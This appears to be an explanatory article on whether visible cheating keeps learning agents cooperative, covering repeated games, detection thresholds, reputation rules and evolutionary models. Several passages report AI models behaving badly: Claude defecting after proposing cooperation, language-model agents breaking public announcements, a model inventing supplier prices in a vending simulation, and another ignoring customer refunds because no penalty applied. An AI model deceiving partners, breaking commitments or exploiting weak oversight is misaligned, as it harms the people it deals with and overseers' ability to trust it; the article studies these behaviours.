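# Does Visible Cheating Keep Learning Agents Cooperative? Theory, Experiments and the Limits of Self-Play Evidence

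## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

Game theorists, economists and evolutionary biologists have long studied cooperation between agents that each pursue their own reward, and artificial intelligence researchers have taken it up more recently. An agent here is anything that chooses acts and receives rewards for them, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. The basic difficulty is that an agent can often take the benefit of a partner's help and give nothing back. One proposed remedy is to make cheating visible, so that other agents can refuse to help the cheat, punish it or avoid it. Cheating may then stop being worthwhile.

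In *From Apology to Action* (2026), language models (AI systems that read and write text) play a game over several rounds and send each other messages. In trial 612, Claude, a model made by Anthropic, proposed that both players cooperate. Its partner cooperated but Claude did not, so Claude benefited from the partner's help without helping in return. Other trials went differently. In trial 7098, for example, Google's Gemini announced that it would cooperate, and both players then did. But in trial 612 Claude both failed to help and broke a promise, and the word "cheating" tends to obscure the difference between the two.

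### Why defection pays in a single meeting

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. It is a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate. Defection means choosing the act that benefits oneself at the partner's or group's expense. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, one player's earnings look like this:

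| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 4 | 1 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns one point more in both cases, so a player who will never meet the partner again, and whom nobody can identify afterwards, has no selfish reason to cooperate. The partner can reason the same way, so both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the single game, meaning the only set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone.

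The donation game is simpler still. A donor can give up an amount c so that a recipient gains a larger amount b. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping leaves the donor 1 worse off than refusing would, but the pair 2 better off. The recipient has no move, so any response to a refusal has to come later or from someone else, which makes the game convenient for studying reputation.

The donation game is a special case of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When two agents each act as donor to the other, each earns 3 − 1 = 2 if both help and 0 if neither does. If only one helps, the helper earns −1 and the other earns 3. Adding one point to every payoff gives the table above. In the donation game, the temptation, or gain from defecting, is always exactly c, whereas in other Prisoner's Dilemmas it can depend on what the partner does.

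The argument for defection holds only if the partners meet once and anonymously. Otherwise, how a player acts now can change their later payoffs. Partners who meet again can use direct reciprocity, in which each treats the other according to how the other treated them. Strangers who know something of each other's past can use indirect reciprocity, in which each treats a partner according to how that partner treated others.

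### Defection and dishonesty

Dishonesty means misrepresenting what one has done, knows or intends to do, and it includes breaking an announced agreement. An agent that announces it will defect and then does so is selfish but honest, and an agent can also lie without defecting.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five language-model agents play the Diner's Dilemma. The diners split the bill equally, so each has a reason to order the expensive dish and let the others pay for most of it. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then placed its order. Agents running Meta's Llama-4-Maverick broke from their announcements 98.4% of the time, and those running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so 96.7% of the time. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and they earned 2.99 on average, close to the 3.00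 payoff for full cooperation. The GPT agents ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00, the payoff when everyone defects. A monitor that checked orders against announcements would have flagged both groups about equally often, while one that checked only orders would have flagged almost nothing in the Llama group.

Researchers also disagree about what to count as a lie. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count any act that differs from the announced one, then sort the lies by who gains. A selfish lie helps the liar and harms the group, a win-win lie helps the liar without harming the group, an altruistic lie helps the group but harms the liar, and a sabotaging lie helps neither. Across nine models and six games played once, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. But the researchers assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen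 the promises they broke, and in most cases their written reasoning showed no awareness of breaking one.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a report on models that run simulated vending-machine businesses, uses a much stricter test. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This test probably misses some lies, while the looser one will flag some honest changes of mind.

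### How the agents learn

A learning agent changes its behaviour in response to reward. Researchers study visible cheating in reinforcement learners, evolving populations and language models, and a penalty affects each through a different mechanism.

A reinforcement learner tries acts and comes to prefer those that have brought more reward. In Q-learning, a standard version, the agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each act a in each situation s, which estimates the total reward that will follow from taking that act there. After every act it revises the number:

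Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that comes next, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in it. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much weight later rewards get. For example, if α = 0.1, γ = 0 and an agent's estimate for defection is 2, then defecting on a cooperator and receiving 4 raises the estimate to 2 + 0.1 × (4 − 2) = 2.2. If the agent cannot tell its partners apart and they cannot identify it, its estimate for defection will tend to settle one point above its estimate for cooperation, as in the table above, whatever mix of partners it meets.

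The agents in Leung, Turrini and colleagues' *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (2026) have slightly more information, because each remembers the last act it knows a partner took. With two possible situations and two possible acts, each agent has four Q-values. An agent plays tit-for-tat, the best-known form of direct reciprocity, if its Q-values are higher for cooperating after cooperation and for defecting after defection.

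Q-learners also have to explore, which means sometimes choosing an action they currently estimate to be worse. Leung and colleagues' agents choose at random in 1% of moves. Half of those random choices match the preferred action, so even a learner that has settled on cooperation defects about once in 200 moves. An observer cannot easily tell one of these random defections from a cheater's first attempt.

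In an evolving population no individual needs to learn at all. Strategies that earn more than the average become more common, and the usual model of this is the replicator dynamics. Let x be the share of cooperators in a population whose members meet at random and anonymously. With the payoffs above, a cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 3x + 1. The average over everyone is 1 + 2x. The share of cooperators changes at a rate equal to x times the gap between their payoff and the average:

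dx/dt = x [3x − (1 + 2x)] = −x(1 − x)

This is negative for every mixed population, so the share of cooperators shrinks. The average payoff falls with it, from near 3 towards 1, even though the better-paid strategy is always the one that spreads. In many models in this tradition, individuals copy others instead of reproducing, and *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) presents reinforcement learning as an alternative to imitation.

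Language models can also adapt without any change to the model itself. In many experiments, the input includes a written record of earlier rounds, and the model's choices shift as the record grows. In the Diner's Dilemma experiment, each agent saw every announcement, order and payoff after each round, then gave every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5, which went into its next private plan. Claude-Opus-4.6 broke its announcement 100% of the time in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. Shi and colleagues warn that this could be a reaction to the wording of the prompt rather than real strategic learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies a related route to cooperation, in which an agent infers from the interaction so far what sort of player it is facing.

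### Self-play and cross-play

What an agent learns depends on the other agents it learns with. Self-play means training or testing an agent against copies of itself or against agents learning by the same method. In cross-play, the agent plays with partners trained separately or built differently.

*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two Q-learners that both start out always defecting can, under certain conditions, learn a cooperative strategy called Pavlov. A Pavlov player cooperates if both players did the same thing in the previous round and defects otherwise. The proof assumes self-play, which the paper names as its major limitation. Earlier simulations without that assumption still showed cooperation most of the time, but the players moved between several strategies.

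Grouping different models together can reveal differences that self-play hides. When Shi and colleagues put different language models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, meaning statements that bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Such mismatches are one reason a single self-play run (one complete training process or simulation from one random starting point) is weak evidence about how an agent will treat unfamiliar agents.

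### What others can see

Observability is how much other agents can learn about an agent's acts, messages or decision rule. "Visible cheating" can therefore mean several things.

The simplest way to make cheating visible is to keep a record of past acts. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) analyses players who sample a few of a partner's earlier games before deciding how to act. If they see what both sides did, they can tell an unprovoked defection from a defection against a defector. If they see only whether a game ended in mutual cooperation, they cannot tell the cheat from the victim. In a third arrangement, they see the partner's act if the opponent cooperated and a blank if the opponent defected. This shows less than the full record, yet the paper calls it "optimal" because it allows cooperation to be an equilibrium in any Prisoner's Dilemma.

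A reputation is a summary of an agent's past conduct that others can use when deciding how to treat it. Such a summary is easier to consult than a full history, but whoever computes it has to decide whether, for example, refusing to help a known cheat counts as bad. Who receives the information also matters. Monitoring is public if all agents receive the same signal about an act, and private if they receive different signals or if only those involved see the act.

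An observer needs both the message and the act to see a gap between them. A log of acts alone would include Claude's defection in trial 612 but not the promise before it. Finally, agents may be able to inspect the decision rule itself, such as a program's source code. Unlike a record, a rule can show what an agent would do in a situation that has not yet come up, including one in which nobody is watching.

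### From detection to learning

Whether visibility sustains cooperation through a cheating agent's own incentives depends on several steps, any of which can fail. Someone must detect the defection and attribute it to the right agent. Future partners must find out about it and respond in a way that lowers the cheating agent's payoff. The cheating agent must then learn from that loss.

Detection fails when a partner has nothing to check a claim against. In Andon Labs' simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 sent a new supplier a list of prices that it said its previous distributor had charged. Each was about 79% of the real price. In another run, a supplier matched a quote that the model had never received. Detection also fails when a monitor flags a cooperative act. The probability of this is the monitor's false-alarm rate, and the probability that it flags a defection is its detection rate. Raising the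 detection rate often raises the false-alarm rate, and an agent that others punish for cooperating has less reason to keep cooperating.

Attribution fails when observers know that a game went badly but not who was responsible, or when a cheat can return under a new name. The victim may also be the only one who learns of a defection, in which case a cheat in a large population can move on to another partner.

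Cheating can draw no response even when everyone involved knows about it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes an earlier round of the vending-machine tests, in which Claude Opus 5 ignored customers' refund requests. In one run it reasoned that this would save money because there was no clear penalty. Agents could email a simulated management, but they always got the same automatic reply and no action followed. Over six runs, Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds, while a rival, GPT-5.6 Sol, paid $655 and still won.

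The last step is the least obvious. A Q-learner with γ = 0 ignores everything after the current reward, so a penalty that arrives a round later cannot lower the value it assigns to the act that caused it. A language model with no record of earlier rounds cannot learn from them. Some agents keep cheating even with the full record. The GPT-5.2 diners broke their announcements at least 90% of the time through all ten rounds, while their trust in each other stayed near the minimum. This may not have been a failure to learn, because with everyone ordering the expensive dish, no diner could have gained by switching alone, and the game had no way to exclude anyone.

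The steps follow one another, so modest failure rates compound. If each of the first four steps succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the rest, only about 66% of defections ever lead to any loss for the cheat (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Whether that is enough depends on the size of the temptation and on how much the agents stand to lose in future interactions.

Visibility may also promote cooperation in ways outside this chain. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), low-reputation agents explore more and high-reputation agents explore less, so reputation changes how agents learn as well as the rewards they receive. In *Emergence of cooperation*, high-reputation agents give more weight to information from their neighbours, and the paper attributes the resulting cooperation to this change in learning rather than to a direct reward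 for cooperating. A rise in cooperation after agents gain reputations therefore doesn't prove that they have learned to cooperate to avoid the consequences of being caught cheating.

### The question in testable form

Does cooperation last longer when cheating is visible than in an otherwise identical setting where it is hidden?

Leung and colleagues' experiment comes close to this form. Their agents choose partners and then play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In one condition, an agent knows only how others have treated it. In the other, a randomly chosen third agent witnesses each game and remembers what both players did. Across 20 simulations with 30 agents each, an average of over 90% of games with witnesses eventually ended in mutual cooperation. Without witnesses, the most common outcome was one player exploiting the other.

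The conditions must be otherwise identical because changes unrelated to witnesses can also raise cooperation. In the same study, mutual cooperation rose from below 20% to above 40% when the researchers let both members of a pair, instead of only the one who had done the choosing, update their views on whom to choose next. Comparing an older experiment without that feature to a newer one with both the feature and a witness would therefore overstate the effect of visibility. Starting populations from scratch tests whether cooperation can arise. To test whether it lasts longer, an experimenter has to keep watching after it has taken hold, preferably with some new cheats in the population, and compare how long it survives in each condition over many runs.

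## Repeated games: how much detection cooperation needs

When agents expect to keep interacting, a defector risks losing future help, so how reliable detection has to be depends on how much that help is worth. The donation game makes this easy to calculate. Suppose that in every round each agent has one chance to help someone at a cost c and one chance to receive help worth b. A monitor flags each defection with probability p, and from the next round on everyone refuses to help the flagged agent. These refusals do not count as defections. The discount factor γ can represent impatience or the probability that another round will follow. If it is the probability of another round, the game lasts ten rounds on average when γ = 0.9 and two when γ = 0.5.

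### The detection threshold

While everyone cooperates, an agent earns b − c per round, which is worth (b − c)/(1 − γ) in total. Defecting once saves c. With probability p, it also costs the agent everything it would have earned from the next round on, worth γ(b − c)/(1 − γ) today. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

c ≤ pγ(b − c)/(1 − γ), or equivalently p ≥ c(1 − γ)/(γ(b − c)).

With b = 3 and c = 1, future cooperation is worth 18 at γ = 0.9. Defecting saves 1, so a defector loses on balance if the monitor catches at least one defection in 18, a detection rate of about 0.056. At γ = 0.5, future cooperation is worth only 2, so the monitor has to catch at least half of all defections. Planning to defect repeatedly does not change these thresholds, because an agent that escapes detection faces the same choice in the next round.

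If detection is certain (p = 1), the condition reduces to γ ≥ c/b, where c/b is one third here. Less patient agents will defect however good the monitoring is.

### False alarms

If the monitor has a false-alarm rate of f, a cooperator keeps its good standing from one round to the next with probability 1 − f. The value V of cooperating then satisfies V = (b − c) + γ(1 − f)V, which gives

V = (b − c)/(1 − γ(1 − f)).

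Defecting raises the chance of a flag from f to p, and a flag wipes out a future worth γV. Cooperation therefore requires

c ≤ γ(p − f)V.

Substituting for V and rearranging gives

p ≥ c(1 − γ)/(γ(b − c)) + f × b/(b − c).

This threshold is the earlier one plus a term for false alarms. With b = 3 and c = 1, each percentage-point increase in the false-alarm rate raises the detection rate required for cooperation by 1.5 percentage points.

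| γ | False-alarm rate f | Detection rate needed | Value of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.056 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 13.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 3.3 |

At γ = 0.9, a 5% false-alarm rate leaves the required detection rate low, at about 0.13. The more serious effect is that the value of cooperating falls by almost a third, from 20 to about 13.8, because in every round 5% of the agents who have done nothing wrong lose all future help.

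Permanent exclusion is often harsher than necessary. Suppose γ = 0.9, f = 0.05 and the monitor catches 90% of defections. If others exclude a flagged agent for one round and then treat it as before, a defection lowers its expected future earnings by about 1.46, which is still more than the 1 it saves. The value of cooperating recovers to about 19.1. With a weaker monitor, exclusions would need to be longer.

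Under this kind of punishment, greater patience lowers the required detection rate, but never below 1.5f, the limit as γ approaches 1. More elaborate strategies can work with less detection. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes a theorem showing that very patient players can sustain cooperation even when public signals carry almost no information. The signals must still statistically distinguish one player's deviations from another's, and players need more patience when the signals are weaker.

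False alarms do more damage when observers cannot tell who caused a failure. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) studies a model in which two partners sometimes fail by bad luck when both cooperate, and always fail when either defects. Later partners see a player's successes and failures but not the acts behind them, so refusing to cooperate with a known defector looks the same on a player's record as betraying a cooperator. With payoffs equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation becomes impossible once more than one in nine joint efforts fails by chance, however long the players expect to live. This result covers equilibria in which partners never play mutual defection when mutual cooperation would also be an equilibrium between them.

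By comparison, the exclusion rule above could tolerate a false-alarm rate of up to 63% at γ = 0.9 if it caught every defection. Part of the gap arises because defectors in Fudenberg and Wolitzky's model stay in the pool of possible partners, and the rest because blame spreads to the innocent players who meet them.

### Who has to learn of a defection

So far, every future partner has known about every flag. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) relax this assumption in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. In their version of the donation game, donors and recipients swap roles after each round and never meet the same partner twice. They prove four propositions about subgame-perfect equilibria, which are sets of strategies that remain equilibria from every point in the game onward, including points that only a deviation would reach. This requirement rules out threats that nobody would want to carry out.

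If the game has a known last round, universal defection is the only such equilibrium, even when everyone sees everything. A donor in the last round gains nothing by helping, so donors defect in that round whatever happened before. Helping in the second-to-last round therefore cannot change what happens in the last, so donors defect in both, and the same argument works back to the first round.

If the game never ends and only the two partners see the donor's act, defection is again the only outcome. The proof is that the recipient will never meet the donor again and nobody else knows what the donor did, so helping lowers the donor's payoff by c without changing the donor's future.

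If everyone sees every act in an endless game, cooperation can be an equilibrium whenever γ ≥ c/b. A donor gives up c now and receives b as a recipient in the next round, so cooperating is worthwhile if γb ≥ c. This matches the earlier threshold for perfect detection.

The last proposition replaces public observation with gossip. Only the recipient sees the donor's act, but the recipient then broadcasts a message to everyone. If recipients tell the truth, donors can respond to the messages as they would to the acts, and the condition is again γ ≥ c/b.

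The proof of the gossip result has a gap, which a small change repairs. In the proof's strategy, donors refuse to help anyone whom a recipient has ever reported for defecting, and recipients report every refusal. A donor that punishes a known defector is therefore reported itself and loses all future help, so it would do better to help the defector. Agents can fix this by ignoring reports of refusals to help known defectors, as some assessment rules do. The strategy from the public-monitoring proof, in which one defection ends all cooperation forever, would not work here because victims would gain by hiding the defection.

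Even after the repair, recipients gain nothing by telling the truth, because their reports do not affect their own payoffs. A slight disadvantage to reporting would be enough to keep them quiet.

### Contagion

The result on private monitoring seems to contradict a well-known earlier one. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when players meet at random, cannot recognise each other and see only their own games. Each player cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everybody.

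Suppose A cheats B. B cannot identify A or warn anyone, but defects against C in the next round. C then starts defecting too, and defection spreads until someone defects against A. The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, so defection reaches much of a community of 1,000 after about ten rounds and much of a community of a million after about twenty. At γ = 0.9, a loss ten rounds away counts for 35% as much as an immediate loss, and a loss twenty rounds away for 12%. Larger communities therefore need more patient members, but Wolitzky notes that the patience required grows only with the logarithm of the population.

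The two results rest on different assumptions. Zhu and colleagues' proof assumes that other agents respond only to public information, whereas contagion spreads through B's own behaviour. It can still reach A when repeat meetings are forbidden, because C can meet A even if B never does again. However, an endless game without repeat meetings needs an endless supply of partners, and in an infinite population with random matching, the contagion is very unlikely to get back to A in time to matter. Zhu and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable for that setting, but private monitoring alone does not rule out cooperation in a finite group.

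One difficulty with contagion is that victims may not want to spread it. If B sees a defection in the first round, B can infer that almost everyone else is still cooperating. By continuing to cooperate, B could slow the collapse and get a few more rounds with cooperative partners.

To see when B would retaliate, we can rescale the payoffs of any Prisoner's Dilemma so that mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection earns 0. Let G be the gain from defecting against a cooperator and L the gain from defecting against a defector. Kandori's solution requires L to be large, so that cooperating with a possible defector is very risky. Pei (2023) points out in *Lecture 16*, lecture notes on these models, that L would have to be implausibly large in a big community. In the donation game, L and G both equal c/(b − c), which is 0.5 when b = 3 and c = 1, so the requirement fails in a large enough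 community.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved this problem by making the punishment milder. After each round everyone sees the same random number, which sometimes triggers an amnesty that returns everyone to cooperation. Ellison sets the chance of an amnesty so that a player in a fully cooperative community is indifferent between cooperating and starting a contagion. Once a contagion has begun, one more defector makes less difference because the existing defectors will reach many of the same people, so a victim prefers to defect, as the strategy requires. This works for any G and L if players are patient enough. Very patient players can do without the shared random number by treating the game as several interleaved games and confining each contagion to one of them.

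Amnesties also help with mistakes. Under Kandori's strategy, one accidental defection eventually ends cooperation permanently, and learning agents make such errors often. If thirty Q-learners each defected by accident once in 200 moves, there would be an accidental defection about every seven rounds. Amnesties let cooperation recover, and Ellison showed that cooperation then survives independent errors at a low rate in a population of fixed size.

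### A few agents who never change

Ellison's argument, as he pointed out himself, does not cover a player who defects in every round, because such a player restarts the contagion after each amnesty. In *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) suppose that each member of an anonymous community has some small, independent probability of being a "bad type" who always defects. They show that as the community grows, the average payoff in any equilibrium falls towards the payoff from mutual defection, however patient the other players are.

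The damage comes from uncertainty about how many bad types there are. A rational player can always imitate a bad type, and to deter this, cooperation would have to fall noticeably with each additional defector. In a large community, the number of bad types varies so much by chance that cooperation cannot fall noticeably with each one, unless there was very little cooperation to begin with. Smaller groups are less affected. If each person is bad with probability ε, the best group size is on the order of 1/ε, or roughly 100 people when 1% are bad.

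Wolitzky reports that even when players can recognise each other, cooperation fails unless their time horizons grow at least in proportion to the population size, N. This is because each player learns about only one partner per round, so keeping track of N people takes a number of rounds proportional to N. But if partners share blacklists of known defectors before they play, horizons only have to be long compared with log N. Increasing a community from 100 to 10,000 members multiplies N by 100 but only doubles log N.

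Strangers can also use records of past behavior to sustain cooperation. In Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin's *Observations on Cooperation*, players in an infinite population see a random sample of what each new partner did in earlier games. A small share of the population consists of committed agents, who follow fixed strategies whether or not they benefit from them. Without these agents, many strategies can sustain cooperation, including some in which players are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Adding committed agents breaks this indifference, because a partner's record then helps predict what that partner will do next.

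If G is greater than L, cooperation collapses completely when players respond only to their partner's record and ignore the date and their own history. The temptation to defect is then strongest against partners with clean records, because they are likely to cooperate. Players who cooperate at all prefer to do so with partners who have bad records, so a bad record attracts at least as much cooperation as a good one. A player who always defects therefore earns more than anyone else. If players can also respond to the date or their own history, the paper proves only that full cooperation is impossible.

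Cooperation can survive if L is greater than G and players see at least two of a partner's past acts. Everyone cooperates with a partner who has no visible defections and defects against one who has two or more. After a single visible defection, some players defect and others cooperate. If everyone ignored single defections, an agent could defect occasionally at almost no risk, since partners would rarely see two at once. But if everyone punished them, several later partners would see each defection and defect in response, other players would then punish those defections, and defections would multiply.

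In an example from the paper, G = 1, L = 3, players see two of their partner's past acts, and the committed agents choose at random. A partner with one visible defection is a committed agent with probability 1/3, and so defects with probability 1/6. Defecting against this partner gains 3 × 1/6 + 1 × 5/6 = 4/3 on average. But the defection appears in two later partners' samples on average, and each partner who responds by defecting lowers the player's payoff by 4. If a share q of players punish single defections, the expected loss is 8q, which equals the gain when q = 1/6. So one player in six should punish a single defection.

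The donation game lies on the border, because G equals L. The same mixture of strategies still sustains cooperation there, but only universal defection is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small group of players who switch strategy together would end up worse off than the rest.

More information does not always help. If observers see only whether each game ended in mutual cooperation, a conflict leaves a mark on both players. Cooperation then requires G to be less than (L + 1)/2. In the donation game, this means b must be more than twice c. Otherwise, future partners have to punish a mark more than half the time to deter defection, and because each conflict leaves two marks, conflicts multiply. The same limit applies when observers see both players' acts, but not under the arrangement described earlier, in which observers cannot see how a partner treated defectors.

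### Why reputations fade

Suppose a seller faces a new customer every day. Customers cannot see how hard the seller works, but they can see a public record of good and bad outcomes, and good outcomes are more common after hard work. They also think the seller might be the kind who always works hard. An ordinary seller can benefit from that belief by working hard, at least for a while. But *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that, in any equilibrium, customers eventually learn that an ordinary seller is ordinary.

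An ordinary seller must cut corners some of the time. If customers were certain that even an ordinary seller would work hard today, they would learn nothing from a bad outcome about which kind of seller they had. The outcome would then do the seller no harm, and the seller would have no reason to work hard. Because an ordinary seller sometimes cuts corners, its bad outcomes are slightly more frequent than those of a seller who always works hard, and customers can detect the difference in a long enough record. As customers' beliefs settle, each new outcome also changes them less, so a single lapse does the seller almost no harm.

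This result depends on noise. If customers saw every act, the first lapse would show them that the seller was ordinary, and fear of that could preserve the seller's reputation forever.

But cooperation can outlast the reputation. In an example that Cripps and colleagues analyse, a seller with a trusting customer earns 2 by working hard and 3 by cutting corners, while a seller who cuts corners with a distrustful customer earns 1. Suppose that hard work leads to a good outcome 90% of the time and cutting corners does so 10% of the time. By the paper's formula, a patient seller whom customers know to be ordinary can still average anything from 1 to about 1.88, depending on the equilibrium. Since these customers have no doubt about the seller's type, they would have to sustain the higher averages by trusting less after bad outcomes, much as in the exclusion rule above. Reputations can also last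 if doubt about the seller's type keeps returning, for example because shops sometimes change hands without customers noticing.

The theorem describes the long run, but the benefits of reputation come early, so an experiment that ends after a few dozen rounds could record the benefits and miss the later decline.

### Universal defection remains an equilibrium

Universal defection is also a possible outcome in all of these games. If nobody ever helps, an agent that helps loses c and gets nothing back, so no agent gains by being the first to change. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that universal defection remains subgame-perfect when agents can gossip, and *Observations on Cooperation* proves that defection is stable however many past acts players see. The theorems show that cooperation is possible under certain conditions, but not that learning agents will reach it.

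The starting point can decide the outcome even when monitoring is perfect. Suppose that a share x of a large population helps every agent without a flag, while the rest always defect. Nobody has a flag in the first round, so both groups receive the same amount of help, but the helpers pay c. The monitor then flags every defector, and the defectors earn nothing more. Helpers continue to benefit when they meet each other, earning x(b − c) per round on average. Over the whole game, helping earns at least as much as defecting only if

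γx(b − c)/(1 − γ) ≥ c, or equivalently x ≥ c(1 − γ)/(γ(b − c)).

The right-hand side is the same as in the original detection threshold. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping is worthwhile if the share of the population that already helps is at least 5.6% for γ = 0.9, or at least 50% for γ = 0.5. Below that share, a learner that tries both strategies will find that defecting earns more, even though the monitor never makes a mistake and full cooperation would be an equilibrium.

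Random exploration may not get a population over this threshold. Enough agents would have to help unflagged agents and refuse flagged ones, and keep doing so until the later rewards arrived. Economists have studied how large groups settle on one equilibrium in games played once, but as of 2022 Wolitzky knew of no such work on repeated games.

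## Evolutionary models: reputation, error and disagreement

Researchers use evolutionary models to study which strategies a population reaches as mutations introduce new ones. In the models below, agents rarely or never meet the same partner twice, so they have to rely on reputation.

### Image scoring

In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (1998), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund gave every player in a simulated donation game a public score. The score starts at 0, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. Each player has a threshold k and helps anyone whose score is at least k. In one simulation, 100 players each had about 2.5 interactions per generation and then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations, every player had k = 0 and so helped anyone whose score was not negative.

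This assessment rule, called image scoring, uses only first-order information: what the donor did. Nowak and Sigmund simplified the model to find out when image scoring can sustain cooperation. In the simplified model, a player is good if it helped the last time it was a donor, and bad if it refused. "Discriminators" help good players and refuse bad ones. They know a partner's reputation with probability q, and otherwise assume that it is good.

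Suppose nearly everyone is a discriminator, and one player considers refusing to help. Refusing saves c but leaves the player with a bad reputation until its next turn as a donor. Because players are equally likely to be donors or recipients, the player can expect one turn as a recipient before then. With probability q the donor in that turn knows about the refusal and withholds b. The expected loss is therefore qb, and helping is worthwhile if

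qb > c, or equivalently q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, donors have to know their partner's reputation more than a third of the time (q > 1/3). The game also has to last long enough for the penalty to take effect. If it can end after any round, cooperation requires more than (qb + c)/(qb − c) rounds on average, which is two rounds when q = 1 and five when q = 0.5.

Knowing everyone's reputation is harder in a large group. When an average of ten randomly chosen players saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

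Mutations made cooperation unstable even when every score was public. In a population without defectors, unconditional helpers earn as much as discriminators do, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once they are common, defectors can exploit them and take over. Discriminators then displace the defectors, and the cycle repeats. Cooperation lasted much longer in simulations that left out the unconditional helpers.

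### Justified refusals

Image scoring, like the gossip strategy before its repair, gives agents a reason not to punish cheaters. Suppose A cheats and B, who knows this, refuses to help A. B now has the same bad reputation as A. If C then refuses to help B, C's reputation suffers too, although neither B nor C has exploited anyone.

In the derivation above, a player who refuses to help saves c and loses qb, whoever the recipient is. If reputation matters enough to make B help a good partner, it therefore matters enough to make B help a bad one, and if everyone helps players who cheat, cheating carries no penalty. This problem arises only once some players have bad reputations, but mistakes soon produce such players. Panchanathan and Boyd showed in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that image scoring cannot sustain cooperation once players make errors.

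The remedy is to use second-order information, meaning that observers consider the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's act. They can then approve of a refusal to help a known cheat. Under third-order rules, they also consider the donor's existing reputation. If reputations are either good or bad, there are 256 such assessment rules and 16 rules for acting on reputations, giving 4,096 combinations. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched for combinations that produce cooperation and resist invasion by rare mutants, and found eight, now known as the "leading eight".

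Under all eight rules, a donor that helps a good recipient gets a good reputation, and one that refuses a good recipient gets a bad one. A good donor that refuses a bad recipient stays good. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) sets out the three other situations, in which the rules differ. The entries below give the donor's new reputation.

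| Rule | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (standing) | Good | Good | Bad |
| L2 (consistent standing) | Bad | Good | Bad |
| L3 (simple standing) | Good | Good | Good |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good |
| L6 (stern judging) | Bad | Bad | Good |
| L7 (staying) | Good | Bad | Bad |
| L8 (judging) | Bad | Bad | Bad |

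Under stern judging, agents earn a good reputation by helping those with a good reputation or refusing to help those with a bad one, and any other action earns them a bad reputation. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found in *Stern-Judging* that this rule emerged in simulations where selection acted on groups as well as individuals.

If everyone shares one record of reputations, these rules can cope with a fair number of mistakes. For simple standing and stern judging, Glynatsi and colleagues prove that cooperation is evolutionarily stable if and only if

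b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)].

Here μ is the chance that a donor receives the wrong reputation, μₑ is the chance that an agent means to help but fails, and ε is the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help. If all three are 5%, b must exceed 1.23c, and if all three are 10%, it must exceed 1.54c. A wrong entry in a shared record does limited damage because others refuse the agent without harming their own reputations, and the agent regains a good reputation by helping the next good recipient it meets.

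### How a disagreement spreads

Under private assessment, each agent keeps its own opinions of the others. Agents may then disagree about whether a refusal was justified.

Suppose that A, B, C, D and E all follow stern judging and begin with good opinions of each other. A helps B, but D and E both mistake this for a refusal and decide that A is bad. Nobody makes another mistake. D is the next donor and A the recipient, so D refuses. E also thinks A is bad and approves, while B and C think A is good and conclude that D is bad. Three more interactions follow:

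| Interaction | Think the donor is good | Think the donor is bad |
|---|---|---|
| D refuses A | E | A, B, C |
| C refuses D | A, B | D, E |
| E refuses C | D | A, B, C |
| B refuses E | A, C | D, E |

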